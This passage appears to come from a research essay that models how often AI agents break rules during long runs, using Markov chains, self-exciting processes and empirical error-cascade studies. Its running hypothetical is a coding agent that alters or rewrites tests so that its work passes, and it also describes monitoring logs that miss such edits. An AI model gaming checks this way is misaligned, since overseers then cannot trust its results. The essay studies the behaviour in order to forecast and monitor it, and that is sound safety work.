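So by step 100, about 95% of runs have deviated at least once, but only 20% are deviant at that moment. Searching the whole log of each run would estimate the 95%. To learn about recovery, we need the 20%, which we can estimate by inspecting the files at the end of each run.

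### Adding irreversible failure

Now suppose that a deviant run can also do something nobody can undo, such as overwriting the only copy of a file. At each deviant step this happens with the failure probability $b$. The matrix gets a third row and column:

| Current state | Next: compliant | Next: deviant | Next: irreversibly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | $1-q$ | $q$ | 0 |
| Deviant | $r$ | $1-r-b$ | $b$ |
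| Irreversibly failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The zero in the top row means a compliant run cannot fail without deviating first. The 1 in the bottom row makes failure an absorbing state. Wang and colleagues use this matrix, with invented values for the three probabilities, to illustrate how errors accumulate in long runs.

If $q$ and $b$ are both above zero, every run eventually fails. LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* proves this for any chain that can reach an absorbing state from every state. With $q = 0.03$ and $b = 0.05$, a run that has not failed has at least a $0.03 \times 0.05 = 0.15\%$ chance of failing within the next two steps, whether it is compliant or deviant. The chance of surviving $k$ pairs of steps is therefore at most $0.9985^k$, which approaches zero as $k$ grows. This bound is crude, but it shows that recovery can only postpone failure in this model. Because real runs end,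 what matters is how long failure takes.

To find the average time, keep only the part of the matrix that describes movement between the compliant and deviant states, and call it $A$:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1-q & q \\ r & 1-r-b \end{pmatrix}$$

The entries of $A^k$ are the probabilities of being in each of these two states after $k$ steps. Adding up $I + A + A^2 + \cdots$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, gives the expected number of steps that a run spends in each state before it fails. As with an ordinary geometric series, the sum is $(I-A)^{-1}$. This is the *fundamental matrix*:

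$$(I-A)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} q & -q \\ -r & r+b \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \frac{1}{qb}\begin{pmatrix} r+b & q \\ r & q \end{pmatrix}$$

The divisor is the determinant, $q(r+b) - qr = qb$. The top row is for a compliant start, and adding its two entries gives the mean time to irreversible failure:

$$\frac{q+r+b}{qb}$$

With $q = 0.03$, $r = 0.12$ and $b = 0.05$, a run that starts compliant takes $0.20/0.0015 = 133.3$ steps on average to reach the irreversible state. It spends an average of 113.3 of those steps compliant and 20 deviant.

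Each deviant step carries a 5% chance of failure, so a run goes through an average of $1/b = 20$ deviant steps before it fails. This average does not depend on $q$ or $r$, and it is the same whether the deviant steps come in one stretch or in many short ones that recovery separates with compliant steps.

### Why the failure hazard starts at zero

Set $r = 0$, so that a deviant run never recovers, and follow 10,000 runs with $q = 0.03$ and $b = 0.05$.

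At step 1, 300 runs deviate and none fails, because a run has to be deviant before it can fail. At step 2, 5% of those 300 fail, which is 15 runs, and another 291 deviate, leaving 576 deviant runs. At step 3, 5% of the 576 fail, or about 29 runs. The number of failures per step has nearly doubled because there are more deviant runs, even though each one's chance of failing is still 5%.

In general, the failure hazard at a step is $b$ times the share of surviving runs that are deviant when the step begins. That share starts at zero and grows as runs deviate. It then levels off because deviant runs fail (or recover, if $r$ is above zero) while fewer compliant runs remain to replace them. In this example the share settles at 60%, so the hazard settles at $0.6 \times 0.05 = 3\%$. This is an average over compliant runs, which have no chance of failing at the next step, and deviant runs, which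 have a 5% chance.

We can also write the whole curve down. A run is still compliant after $n$ steps with probability $0.97^n$. To be deviant but not failed, it must have deviated at some step $k$ and then survived $n-k$ steps at 95% each. Adding this up over every possible $k$ gives $1.5\,(0.97^n - 0.95^n)$. The probability of not having failed is the sum of the two:

$$S_n = 2.5 \times 0.97^n - 1.5 \times 0.95^n$$

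For $n = 10$ this is $1.8436 - 0.8981 = 0.9455$, so 5.5% of runs have failed. For $n = 100$ it is $0.1189 - 0.0089 = 0.1100$, and 89% have failed.

A tester who sees only the 10-step result and assumes a constant hazard would calculate the chance of surviving 100 steps as $0.9455^{10} = 0.571$. That gives a failure risk of about 43% instead of 89%.

| Step | Failure hazard at this step | Failed by this step | Constant-hazard prediction from step 10 |
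|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.15% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.54% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 1.6% | 17.8% | 10.6% |
| 50 | 2.4% | 57.0% | 24.5% |
| 100 | 2.8% | 89.0% | 42.9% |

The constant-hazard prediction is too high before step 10 and much too low afterwards. It also implies a mean time to failure of 179 steps, while the correct mean is $0.08/0.0015 = 53.3$ steps.

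Short tests can still give a good forecast if the tester records the state at every step. In 1,000 ten-step runs, about 263 would deviate, with a total of about 1,090 deviant steps, of which 55 would end in irreversible failure. Dividing 55 by 1,090 gives $b = 0.05$, and the first deviations give $q$. The tester could then calculate the 89% without any 100-step runs, but only by assuming that $q$ and $b$ stay the same later in the run, which ten-step runs cannot check.

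### The long-run hazard

The eigenvalues of $A$ determine the level at which the hazard settles. In the formula for $S_n$ above, they are 0.97 and 0.95. The term with the smaller eigenvalue shrinks faster, so after many steps the surviving share is multiplied by roughly the larger eigenvalue, $\lambda$, at each step. The long-run hazard is therefore $1-\lambda$.

For general $q$, $r$ and $b$, write $x = 1-\lambda$. The two possible values of $x$ are the eigenvalues of $I-A$. The sum of a matrix's eigenvalues is the sum of its diagonal entries, here $q+r+b$, and their product is its determinant, here $qb$. They are therefore the solutions of

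$$x^2 - (q+r+b)\,x + qb = 0$$

The smaller solution is the long-run hazard:

$$x = \frac{(q+r+b) - \sqrt{(q+r+b)^2 - 4qb}}{2} \approx \frac{qb}{q+r+b}$$

The approximation drops $x^2$ from the equation, which is accurate when $qb$ is much smaller than $(q+r+b)^2$. With $r = 0.12$, the exact hazard is 0.78% per step and the approximation gives 0.75%. The approximation is much less accurate with $r = 0$, where the exact hazard is the smaller of $q$ and $b$, which is 3%, and the approximation gives 1.9%. The exact square-root formula is therefore the better choice for agents that rarely recover.

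The equation also implies that failure times alone cannot determine all three probabilities, because the failure curve for a run that starts compliant depends only on the sum $q+r+b$ and the product $qb$. For example, an agent with $q = 0.03$, $r = 0.12$ and $b = 0.05$ has the same sum and product (up to rounding) as an agent that never recovers, with $q = 0.0078$ and $b = 0.1922$. The two agents therefore have the same failure risk at every step, including 52% by step 100. But 95% of the first agent's runs have deviated at least once by then, compared with 54% of the second agent's. Someone who recorded only the time of each failure, even for a million runs, could not tell whether the agent ever recovers.

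### A ladder of severity

A single deviant state covers both changing a number in one test and deleting the whole test file. Several states ordered by severity, such as compliant, minor, serious and irreversible, may be more useful.

One way to assign them is to record the worst thing the agent has done so far. The log then settles the state at every step, and nobody has to judge whether a deviation is over. If the run climbs one rung at a time, with probabilities of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, the matrix is

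$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.97 & 0.03 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.96 & 0.04 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.95 & 0.05 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every entry below the diagonal of the transition matrix is zero because the state records the worst violation so far, which cannot become less severe. The mean time to failure is the sum of the average times spent in each earlier state, $33.3 + 25 + 20 = 78.3$ steps.

The extra state makes early failures even rarer. Only 0.58% of runs fail by step 10. If the hazard stayed constant, 5.7% would fail by step 100, but in this chain 74% do. A ten-step test would therefore make the agent look much safer than it is.

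A chain like this eventually reaches the top rung. In a LibreTexts exercise, a process starts at 1 and moves at each step to a larger whole number, up to 5, with equal chances for each. It always reaches 5, taking $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 2.08$ steps on average. Likewise, if each rung of the severity ladder has some chance of leading upwards, the model implies that every sufficiently long run ends in irreversible failure and that no run recovers. Both results follow from the decision to record the worst state so far, not from how agents behave, and would hold even for an agent that repaired every mistake within a step.

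This can distort forecasts as well. Suppose runs follow the three-state chain with $q = 0.03$, $r = 0.12$ and $b = 0.05$, but a researcher marks each run as deviant forever after its first deviation. In the step right after that deviation, the run has a 5% chance of irreversible failure. Twenty steps later, if it has survived, the chance per step is about 0.9%, because the agent has probably recovered, but the run is still marked deviant. If the researcher estimates $b$ from the steps immediately after first deviations, the fitted chain has $b = 0.05$ and $r = 0$. Its failure risk by step 100 is 89%, while the true risk is 52%. An estimate from longer logs would average high and low risks, making it too low right after a deviation and too high later.

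The alternative is to record how bad the situation is *now*, so that the state can go down as well as up. This requires deciding what counts as recovery, which is easy when an agent restores a deleted test file but harder when it has lied to a colleague.

### The agent reads its whole history

The main objection to all of these chains is that the Markov property is false for language-model agents. An agent that broke a rule and then repaired the damage can still read both events in its transcript, so there is no reason to expect it to behave exactly like an agent that never broke one.

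In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) models step-by-step reasoning as a Markov chain, but raises the same objection and calls the model an approximation. Its predicted error rates came within 5% of the measured ones on synthetic tasks, but this was an easy test because those tasks had a fixed error rate at every step. On natural tasks the curves had the right shape, but the constants could be wrong by a factor of two or three. An error of that size matters over a long run. If the hazard is 3% per step instead of 1%, the risk by step 100 is 95% instead of 63%.

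The Markov property can fail even if the agent ignores its past. In an exercise from Grinstead and Snell's *Markov Chains*, a friend picks one of two coins at random, one fair and one with heads on both sides, and keeps tossing it. The chance that the next toss is a head is 5/6 after one head and 9/10 after two heads in a row, so it depends on more than the last toss. The mixture of safe and risky tasks described earlier has the same effect on agent logs. A chain that uses only the current state will underestimate the risk for a run that is compliant now but has already deviated three times.

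The standard reply is to enlarge the state until it contains whatever part of the past matters. This always works if the state is made large enough. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves that a language model is exactly a Markov chain if the state is the entire content of its context window, the text it can read at once. A toy model with two possible tokens and a window of three has $2 + 4 + 8 = 14$ states. GPT-3 (2020) has a transition matrix with about $10^{9632}$ nonzero entries, compared with about $5 \times 10^{11}$ tokens of training text. Agents also read files and tool outputs that the model did not write, so an exact chain for an agent would need to include the state of its surroundings too.

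So the objection has an answer in principle, but nobody could estimate such a chain by counting transitions in logs. Smaller enlargements are possible. The simplest is to add a separate "recovered" state with its own probability of deviating again, so that the model no longer assumes a repaired run is just as likely to deviate as one that never has. Another is to define the state as the run's last two conditions instead of only the latest. If each step is recorded as compliant or deviant, the number of possible histories doubles with every further step and reaches 1,024 after ten.

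Each new state needs its own data. To estimate a probability of about 3% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, a researcher needs roughly 1,100 steps that start from that state. If the run is in that state only 1% of the time, this takes about 110,000 logged steps. The histories that matter most for safety, such as several violations followed by a repair, are likely to be among the rarest.

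Researchers can test whether including more history in the state improves the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes software that groups the steps in agent logs into states and fits an absorbing chain that ends in success or failure. It compares a chain that uses only the current state with one that also uses the previous state, by a criterion that penalises extra parameters. With five states besides the endings, the simpler chain has 30 free probabilities and the larger one has 150. The criterion favours the larger chain only if it improves the log-likelihood by more than 120. With few logs, it will usually favour the simpler chain even if the agent's next step depends on earlier states. The comparison could also miss the effect of a violation 50 steps ago, because the larger chain includes only one earlier state. The software therefore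 also checks whether the fitted chain reproduces the times at which runs end.

Choosing states that match a suspected cause may be better than adding more past steps. When the coding agent restores the test file, the forbidden edit is still in the transcript. If the altered file makes further violations more likely, perhaps because other code now depends on it, restoring it should bring the risk back down. If the agent is imitating its own earlier behaviour, restoring the file may do little. Tracking the file and the transcript separately takes only four states and makes it possible to distinguish these two explanations. One of the four, in which the file is still altered but the agent can no longer see the edit in the transcript, arises only when software shortens or summarises the transcript during a long run.

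## How the two kinds of model differ in their risk curves

Some self-exciting processes are also Markov chains, but the two kinds of model make different predictions about what raises and lowers an agent's risk.

### Where the two families meet

Take the per-step self-exciting model and set $\beta = 1$, so that a violation affects only the step right after it. The formula shrinks to

$$p_n = \mu + \alpha X_{n-1}$$

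The chance of a violation is $\mu$ after a clean step and $\mu + \alpha$ after a violation. This is the two-state chain, if "deviant" means that the latest step was a violation. The entry probability $q$ is $\mu$, and the chance of staying deviant, $1-r$, is $\mu + \alpha$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\alpha = (1-r) - q$$

The excitation $\alpha$ equals the probability of a deviant step after a deviant one, minus that probability after a compliant one. With $q = 0.03$ and $r = 0.12$, it is $0.88 - 0.03 = 0.85$. The branching ratio $\eta$ is also 0.85, because $\beta$ is 1, and the long-run rate $\mu/(1-\eta)$ is $0.03/0.15 = 20\%$, the same as the chain's plateau. If $q + r$ is more than 1, $\alpha$ is negative and each violation makes the next one less likely.

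This works only if every deviant step is itself a violation. In the earlier coding example, a run is deviant as long as the test file contains a forbidden edit, but most of the steps taken during that time may break no rule.

A self-exciting process with a longer memory can be Markov too. With exponential decay, the current rate is enough to forecast the process, so it can serve as part of the state, as Laub and colleagues explain. *Hawkes process and Edgeworth expansion with application to maximum likelihood estimator* traces the result to a 1975 paper by Oakes. In steps, the next probability depends only on the present one and on what happens now:

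$$p_{n+1} = \mu + (1-\beta)(p_n - \mu) + \alpha X_n$$

With $\mu = 0.03$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the probability of another violation is 13% right after the first. It then rises to 21% if the agent breaks the rule again and falls to 11% if it doesn't. The number of possible levels can double with each step, so the transition matrix for a long run would be too large to write down. If the effect of a violation decays more slowly than exponentially, the current rate isn't enough to predict later risk, because one recent violation and several old ones can produce the same rate now, but the rate will fall faster after the recent one.

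Models in both families can have the Markov property, so a more useful difference is where the state comes from. In a Hawkes process, anyone with a list of violation times can calculate the state. In a chain, it can be a fact about the agent or its files that somebody has to observe or infer. Morariu-Patrichi and Pakkanen (2017), in *Hybrid marked point processes*, call these the event viewpoint and the state viewpoint.

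### Two thought experiments

Suppose an agent normally has a 3% chance of a violation at each step, and a 13% chance when its risk is raised. The self-exciting model raises the risk after a recent violation, whereas the Markov chain raises it while the agent is in a deviant state.

The coding agent might read an old comment in the code and wrongly conclude that it may change the tests. Its risk of a violation at the next step is then 3% under the self-exciting model, because it hasn't changed any tests yet, and 13% under the chain, because it is already in the deviant condition. If it keeps the false belief for ten steps, its chance of at least one violation is 26% under the self-exciting model and 75% under the chain. A researcher could test this by inserting such a comment into half of a set of runs and comparing first violations between the two halves. A defender of the self-exciting model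 could attribute a difference to the comment raising the baseline rate $\mu$, but excitation would then play no part in the explanation.

Suppose the agent has altered a test, and software that shortens long transcripts then deletes every record of the edit but leaves the file altered. Under the Markov chain, the risk stays at 13% until somebody restores the file. The self-exciting model's prediction depends on why violations make later ones more likely. Its formula includes the times of violations but not the transcript, so taken literally, the edit still raises the risk until its effect fades. But if the agent breaks rules because it reads and imitates its own earlier behaviour, deleting the record removes the cause, and the risk drops to 3% at once.

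If the deletion in the same experiment also affects the monitoring log, a tool that calculates risk from logged violations will report a 3% risk, while one that inspects the test file will report 13%.

Real agents could fall between the two kinds of model. If deleting the edit lowered the risk from 13% to 8%, half of the increase would have come from the transcript and half from something that remained after the deletion. Morariu-Patrichi and Pakkanen define a hybrid model that can describe such cases, in which each event can change the state and the state determines how strongly past events excite new ones. For instance, a forbidden edit might add 0.1 to the violation rate while the file is altered and 0.05 after it is restored. They developed the model for financial markets, where buy and sell orders trigger further orders and change the price, and they report significant state dependence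 in trading data.

### Fading and recovery

In a self-exciting process with exponential decay, an agent's risk gradually returns to normal without any action by the agent. In a Markov chain, the risk stays fully elevated until the agent recovers, which happens all at once at a random time.

The two models can still have the same average risk. Suppose a violation has just raised the risk to 13%, and ignore any new violations or deviations. In a self-exciting model with $\beta = 0.2$, the risk ten steps later is $3\% + 10\% \times 0.8^{10} = 4.1\%$ in every run. In a chain with $r = 0.2$, 10.7% of runs have not recovered by then and are still at 13%, while the rest are back at 3%, so the average is also 4.1%.

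A researcher can't tell fading from recovery by plotting average risk against time since a violation, but can by inspecting the files. Under the Markov chain, the files separate runs with a 13% risk from runs with a 3% risk, whereas under pure fading they don't help predict risk. If the increase in risk fades, giving the agent ten harmless steps will lower its risk in every run, but if recovery is an event, the supervisor should try to bring it about, for example by restoring the file.

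Clean steps also affect the risk differently in the two models. In the self-exciting model, ten clean steps lower the risk only because time has passed. In the chain, they are also evidence that the agent has recovered, since a deviant agent would probably have broken the rule again. A run stays both deviant and clean for ten steps with probability $(0.8 \times 0.87)^{10} = 2.7\%$, and recovers while staying clean with probability 45.1%. Only 5.6% of clean runs are therefore still deviant, and their average risk is 3.6%, compared with the 4.1% expected from elapsed time alone. This difference is small and would take a lot of data to detect.

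### How much worse is escalation?

The answer depends on which non-escalating agent we use for comparison. Suppose one violation in ten is severe, meaning that nobody can undo it. Suppose also that the agent keeps working after a severe violation. The baseline rate $\mu$ is 0.03, the branching ratio $\eta$ is 0.5 and the run lasts 100 steps.

The easiest way to calculate the severe risk is to go through families of violations, each made up of a spontaneous violation and everything that descends from it. Let $z$ be the probability that a violation is not severe, here 0.9, and let $G(z)$ be the probability that a whole family contains no severe violation. For that to happen, the first violation must not be severe, and none of its direct offspring may start a family that contains a severe one. The number of direct offspring follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\eta$, so all of their families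 are free of severe violations with probability $e^{\eta(G(z)-1)}$. Therefore

$$G(z) = z\, e^{\eta\,(G(z)-1)}$$

$G(z)$ appears on both sides, so we solve for it by repeated substitution. Starting from 0.82, the right-hand side gives 0.8225, then 0.8236, and the values settle at 0.8243. So 17.6% of families contain a severe violation. We can check this using the distribution of family sizes, which is Borel according to *Conditional Uniformity and Hawkes Processes* (2022). With $\eta = 0.5$, 61% of families consist of one violation, 18% of two and 8% of three. Averaging $0.9^N$ over all family sizes $N$ also gives 0.8243.

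A run has 3 spontaneous violations on average, so the probability of at least one severe violation is $1 - e^{-3 \times 0.1757} = 41\%$.

| 100 steps | Expected violations | At least one violation | At least one severe violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-exciting, $\eta = 0.5$ | 6 | 95.0% | 41% |
| No excitation, same baseline rate | 3 | 95.0% | 26% |
| No excitation, same average rate | 6 | 99.8% | 45% |

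At the same baseline rate, excitation raises the risk of a severe violation from 26% to 41%, because each spontaneous violation leads to one more on average. Each extra violation is another chance of a severe one.

With the same average rate, excitation *lowers* the chance that a run has at least one severe violation, from 45% to 41%. Both agents now commit 6 violations and 0.6 severe ones per run on average. The escalating agent's violations come in clusters, so its severe ones more often land in the same run, leaving more runs with none. Its runs with a severe violation contain 1.46 of them on average, compared with 1.33 for the other agent.

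These figures include a few descendants that would arrive after step 100. Leaving them out lowers the escalating agent's expected count to 5.7 violations and its severe risk to 40%. That is still lower than the 43% risk for an agent without excitation that also averages 5.7 violations.

The right comparison depends on the question. A developer who wants to know how much it would help to stop violations from triggering others, perhaps by resetting the transcript after each one, should hold the baseline rate equal. Someone choosing between two agents with the same number of logged violations should hold the average rate equal, and may find the escalating agent slightly safer by this measure.

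The size of the effect also depends on how rare severe violations are. If only one violation in 1,000 is severe, a run almost never contains two severe ones. Excitation then doubles the risk from 0.3% to 0.6% when the baseline is held equal, but makes practically no difference when the average rate is held equal.

Both comparisons assume that triggered violations are no more likely to be severe than spontaneous ones. If triggered violations are severe with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, the escalating agent's risk is 50%, higher than in either comparison.

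### The shapes side by side

The table shows each model's value at step 100 and the shape of its curve. All four use 0.03 for the first violation or deviation. The self-exciting model has $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.2$. The chains have $r = 0.12$, and the three-state chain also has $b = 0.05$. In the constant and self-exciting models, one violation in ten is irreversible. In the constant model, each violation is undone one step later. For the chains, the count is the number of deviant steps.

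| Model | At least one violation | Expected number | Deviant at this step | Irreversible failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 95%, flattens towards 100% | 3.0, straight line | 3%, flat | 26%, hazard flat at 0.3% |
| Self-exciting | 95%, same curve | 5.7, steepens, then straight | No such state, but the violation rate climbs from 3% to 6% | 40%, hazard climbs from 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Two-state chain | 95%, same curve | 18.9, steepens, then straight | 20%, climbs to a plateau | No such state |
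| Three-state chain | 95%, same curve | 10.6, levels off at 20 | 7%, after a peak of 14% at step 16 | 52%, hazard climbs from zero to 0.8% |

The shapes of the curves can be compared across rows, but their heights can't, because the excitation and the recovery probability are chosen separately. The first column is the same for every model, but the last column can help to choose between them. The self-exciting model allows an irreversible failure at the first step, while the three-state chain doesn't, because a run has to deviate first.

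The failure curve also depends on where the run starts. In the three-state chain, the failure hazard is $b$ times the share of surviving runs that are deviant. *Hazard-rate representation for Phase-Type distributions* gives the general rule for any chain with an absorbing state. If an agent takes over a session in which the test file is already altered, that share starts at 100%, so the failure hazard starts at 5% and then falls towards 0.8% as some runs fail and others recover. About 26% of these runs have failed by step 10, compared with 4% of those that started compliant.

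Aalen and Gjessing (2001), in *Understanding the Shape of the Hazard Rate*, find the same pattern in a chain with five states in a row and an absorbing state at one end. The hazard falls if the process starts next to the absorbing state, rises if it starts at the far end, and rises and then falls if it starts in the middle. In all three cases, it settles at 0.037 per unit of time. For an agent that moves through levels of severity, a falling failure hazard may therefore reflect only that the agent started at a high level.

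Aalen and Gjessing apply this to heart attacks, after which the death rate is very high and then drops sharply. One explanation is that some patients were always at much higher risk and die first, and a model built on that idea fits the data well. The other is that every patient starts close to death and the survivors move away from it. Individual patients become safer under the second explanation, but not necessarily under the first.

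### Pooling unlike tasks

The first explanation also applies to agent evaluations that combine safe and risky tasks, as the mixture described earlier did. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) illustrates it with people released from prison, whose rate of reoffending could fall with time since release even if no individual's risk changed.

To apply their numbers to agents, suppose that 800 of 1,000 tasks have a 6% chance of a first violation at every step, and the other 200 have a 1% chance.

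| At step | Risky tasks still without a violation | Safer tasks still without a violation | Observed hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 5.0% |
| 26 | 170 | 156 | 3.6% |
| 51 | 36 | 121 | 2.2% |
| 101 | 2 | 73 | 1.1% |

The observed hazard falls by more than three quarters, although no single run becomes safer. The two risky runs that are still clean at step 101 have the same 6% chance of a violation as they had at the start. A developer would therefore be wrong to conclude that agents settle down after 100 steps and to relax the monitoring from then on.

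Pooling can even make a rising hazard appear to fall. In another of Vaupel and Yashin's examples, 95% of a population has a hazard that grows by 0.002 with each unit of time, and the other 5% is immune. In a set of agent tasks, the immune 5% could be tasks with no opportunity to break a rule. If we count time in steps, the observed hazard climbs to 6.4% at around step 44, then drops below 1% by step 75. By then, the hazard on the tasks where a violation is possible has reached 15%.

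Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, studies the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to last even longer. He shows that the observed hazard can decline in the long run even if every individual hazard grows as a power of time, as long as the scales of those hazards are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. This long-run decline disappears if individual hazards grow exponentially. If they are constant and none is below some fixed minimum, the observed hazard eventually stops declining, as it does at 1% in the example. Ord calls the gain in robustness evidential, not causal, because surviving shows that a thing was probably robust all along.

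Running each task more than once helps distinguish a hazard that falls within each run from a mix of safer and riskier tasks. In the two-group example, 15.7% of runs are still clean after 50 steps. If all tasks were alike and the hazard fell within each run, two runs of the same task would both be clean with probability $0.157^2 = 2.5\%$. With two groups the probability is 7.5%, because a clean first run suggests that the task is one of the safer ones. Zhao builds a general method on this idea and shows to what extent the hazard within a task can be inferred from the agreement between repeated runs.

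### Half-lives and the success of long tasks

The same problem arises in a debate about why agents fail at long tasks. METR, a research organisation, measures how often agents succeed at tasks that take humans different amounts of time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. An agent that succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks would then succeed at 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. This one-parameter curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own two-parameter curve. It also implies that the longest task an agent can complete 80% of the time is 0.32 times as long as the longest one it can complete half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, the measured ratio was 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of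 error.

Gus Hamilton then reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change with time:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, $s$ sets the time scale, and $\kappa$ is the shape parameter. The hazard is constant if $\kappa$ is 1, as Ord first proposed, and falls over the course of the task if $\kappa$ is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of $\kappa$ were below 1 for every model, which led Ord to give up the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He put the typical $\kappa$ at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

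The new shape matters most for very short and very long tasks. For an agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, a shape of 0.6 raises the predicted success rate on four-hour tasks from 6% to 20% and lowers it on six-minute tasks from 93% to 84%. The longest task it can complete 99% of the time falls from 52 seconds to 3 seconds. Such extreme predictions are very uncertain. Ord notes that METR's type of curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and that the two differ by a factor of 20 on the 99% figure.

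These fits don't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Ord warned in a footnote to the 2025 paper that pooling easier and harder tasks could have the same effect. When Zhao simulated such a pool with a constant hazard within each task, the Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53, lower than the 0.6 that Ord found persuasive. In Zhao's model, the shape fitted to pooled tasks is only a lower limit for the shape within a task. Zhao also cites concurrent work that used repeated runs to correct for differences between METR's tasks and found shapes above 1, which would mean a rising hazard.

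That correction assumes that the first part of a long task is as hard as a short task of the same length. Zhao tested a version of this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which the 24-step task was identical to the first half of the 48-step one. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Most of the drop seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. So comparing short and long tasks can't show how risk changes during one long run, even when the steps are the same.

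METR's data also differ from a violation curve because they record whether an agent completed a task, with task length measured in human working time, while the curve follows rule-breaking from step to step within a run. An agent can fail a task without breaking any rule, or break a rule and still pass, as the coding agent would if the scoring relied on the tests it had rewritten.

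## Evidence that one deviation makes the next more likely

The most direct way to test whether one deviation causes another is to insert a deviation into an agent's history and see what the agent does next. Researchers have done this with both honest errors and rule violations. Others have counted how often one deviation follows another in ordinary runs. These counts are easy to use in the models, but they don't show whether the first deviation caused the second.

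### Errors that researchers inserted

Sinha and colleagues ran the clearest experiment on unintentional errors. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but their accuracy fell over later turns.

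Sinha and colleagues tested whether the models' own earlier mistakes led to new ones or whether the models coped badly with long transcripts regardless of content. They rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen fraction was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell further as that fraction rose, although the number of turns stayed the same. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were correct, but inserted errors still lowered their accuracy.

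Telling models to write out their reasoning before answering did not stop earlier errors from making later ones more likely. The effect disappeared in thinking models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to reason before every answer. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 with a completely wrong history as with a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Another possibility is that the models approach each turn afresh because the transcript leaves out their earlier reasoning. Removing the history also helped models without thinking, while telling them to check their answers helped only partly.

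So for this task, the jump $\alpha$ is above zero for models without thinking and close to zero for thinking models. We can learn little about the decay $\beta$ from the experiment, because the errors were scattered through the history rather than placed at a known distance from turn 100.

### Errors in ordinary runs

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs from software engineering, computer use and science in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. Every step in the software engineering and computer use runs has a label. A step counts as wrong if the agent committed to a decision that was wrong on the evidence it had and led away from any path to a solution.

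| Chance that the next step is wrong | After a correct step | After a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

Hard tasks could produce these large differences without any error causing another. Suppose that 66% of steps go wrong in the 4.4% of runs with hard tasks, that 2% go wrong in the other runs, and that earlier steps never affect later ones. Pooling all the runs still gives an error rate of about 40% after a wrong step and 3% after a correct one, as in the software data.

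*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) addresses part of this problem by comparing each run with itself. The data come from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models attempted 108 tool-use tasks three times each. Lee kept only the cases where a model both succeeded and failed at the same task. A tool call counted as off path if at most half of the successful runs by other model families had used that tool. Across 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls, an off-path call raised the chance that the next one was also off path by 22.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 20.2 to 25.2).

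The calculation gives each run its own average rate, so a run that is off path throughout can't create the effect. This correction lowers the estimate slightly, because picking an off-path call leaves fewer off-path calls among the rest. If 4 of the 24 calls in a run are off path, picking one of them leaves 3 among the other 23 (13%), while picking an on-path call leaves 4 (17%). If earlier calls had no effect on later ones, the estimate would therefore be a few points below zero.

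Other biases go in the opposite direction. Adjusting for each run's average does not remove the effect of a difficult stretch within a run. An agent that picks an unusual tool may also need to call it several times. In one of Lee's examples, a model completed a task in six calls. On another attempt, it made the same first five calls, switched to a different tool for fetching web pages, and then made 32 more off-path calls without finishing.

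An off-path call is also a very weak kind of deviation. It breaks no rule, and it may not be an error, since the agent may have found an unusual solution that works. Lee's result is evidence that runs drift, but we can't use it to estimate how much one violation raises the risk of another.

### From paired error rates to model parameters

If only the latest step matters, the self-exciting model and the two-state chain are the same, as shown earlier, and we need only these paired rates. The difference between the two rates is $\alpha$, and the long-run share of wrong steps is $q/(1-\alpha)$. For software, the share is $0.030/(1-0.374) = 4.8\%$.

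Lee calls 18.1% the "baseline rate" of off-path calls but doesn't define the term. It could mean the rate after an on-path call or the rate among all calls. Lee's remark that the increase more than doubles this baseline fits either reading, so the table shows both.

| | After no deviation ($q$) | After a deviation ($1-r$) | $\alpha$ | Long-run deviant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% | 0.374 | 4.8% |
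| Errors, computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% | 0.528 | 11.2% |
| Off-path calls, if 18.1% is the rate after an on-path call | 18.1% | 40.8% | 0.227 | 23.4% |
| Off-path calls, if 18.1% is the rate among all calls | 14.0% | 36.7% | 0.227 | 18.1% |

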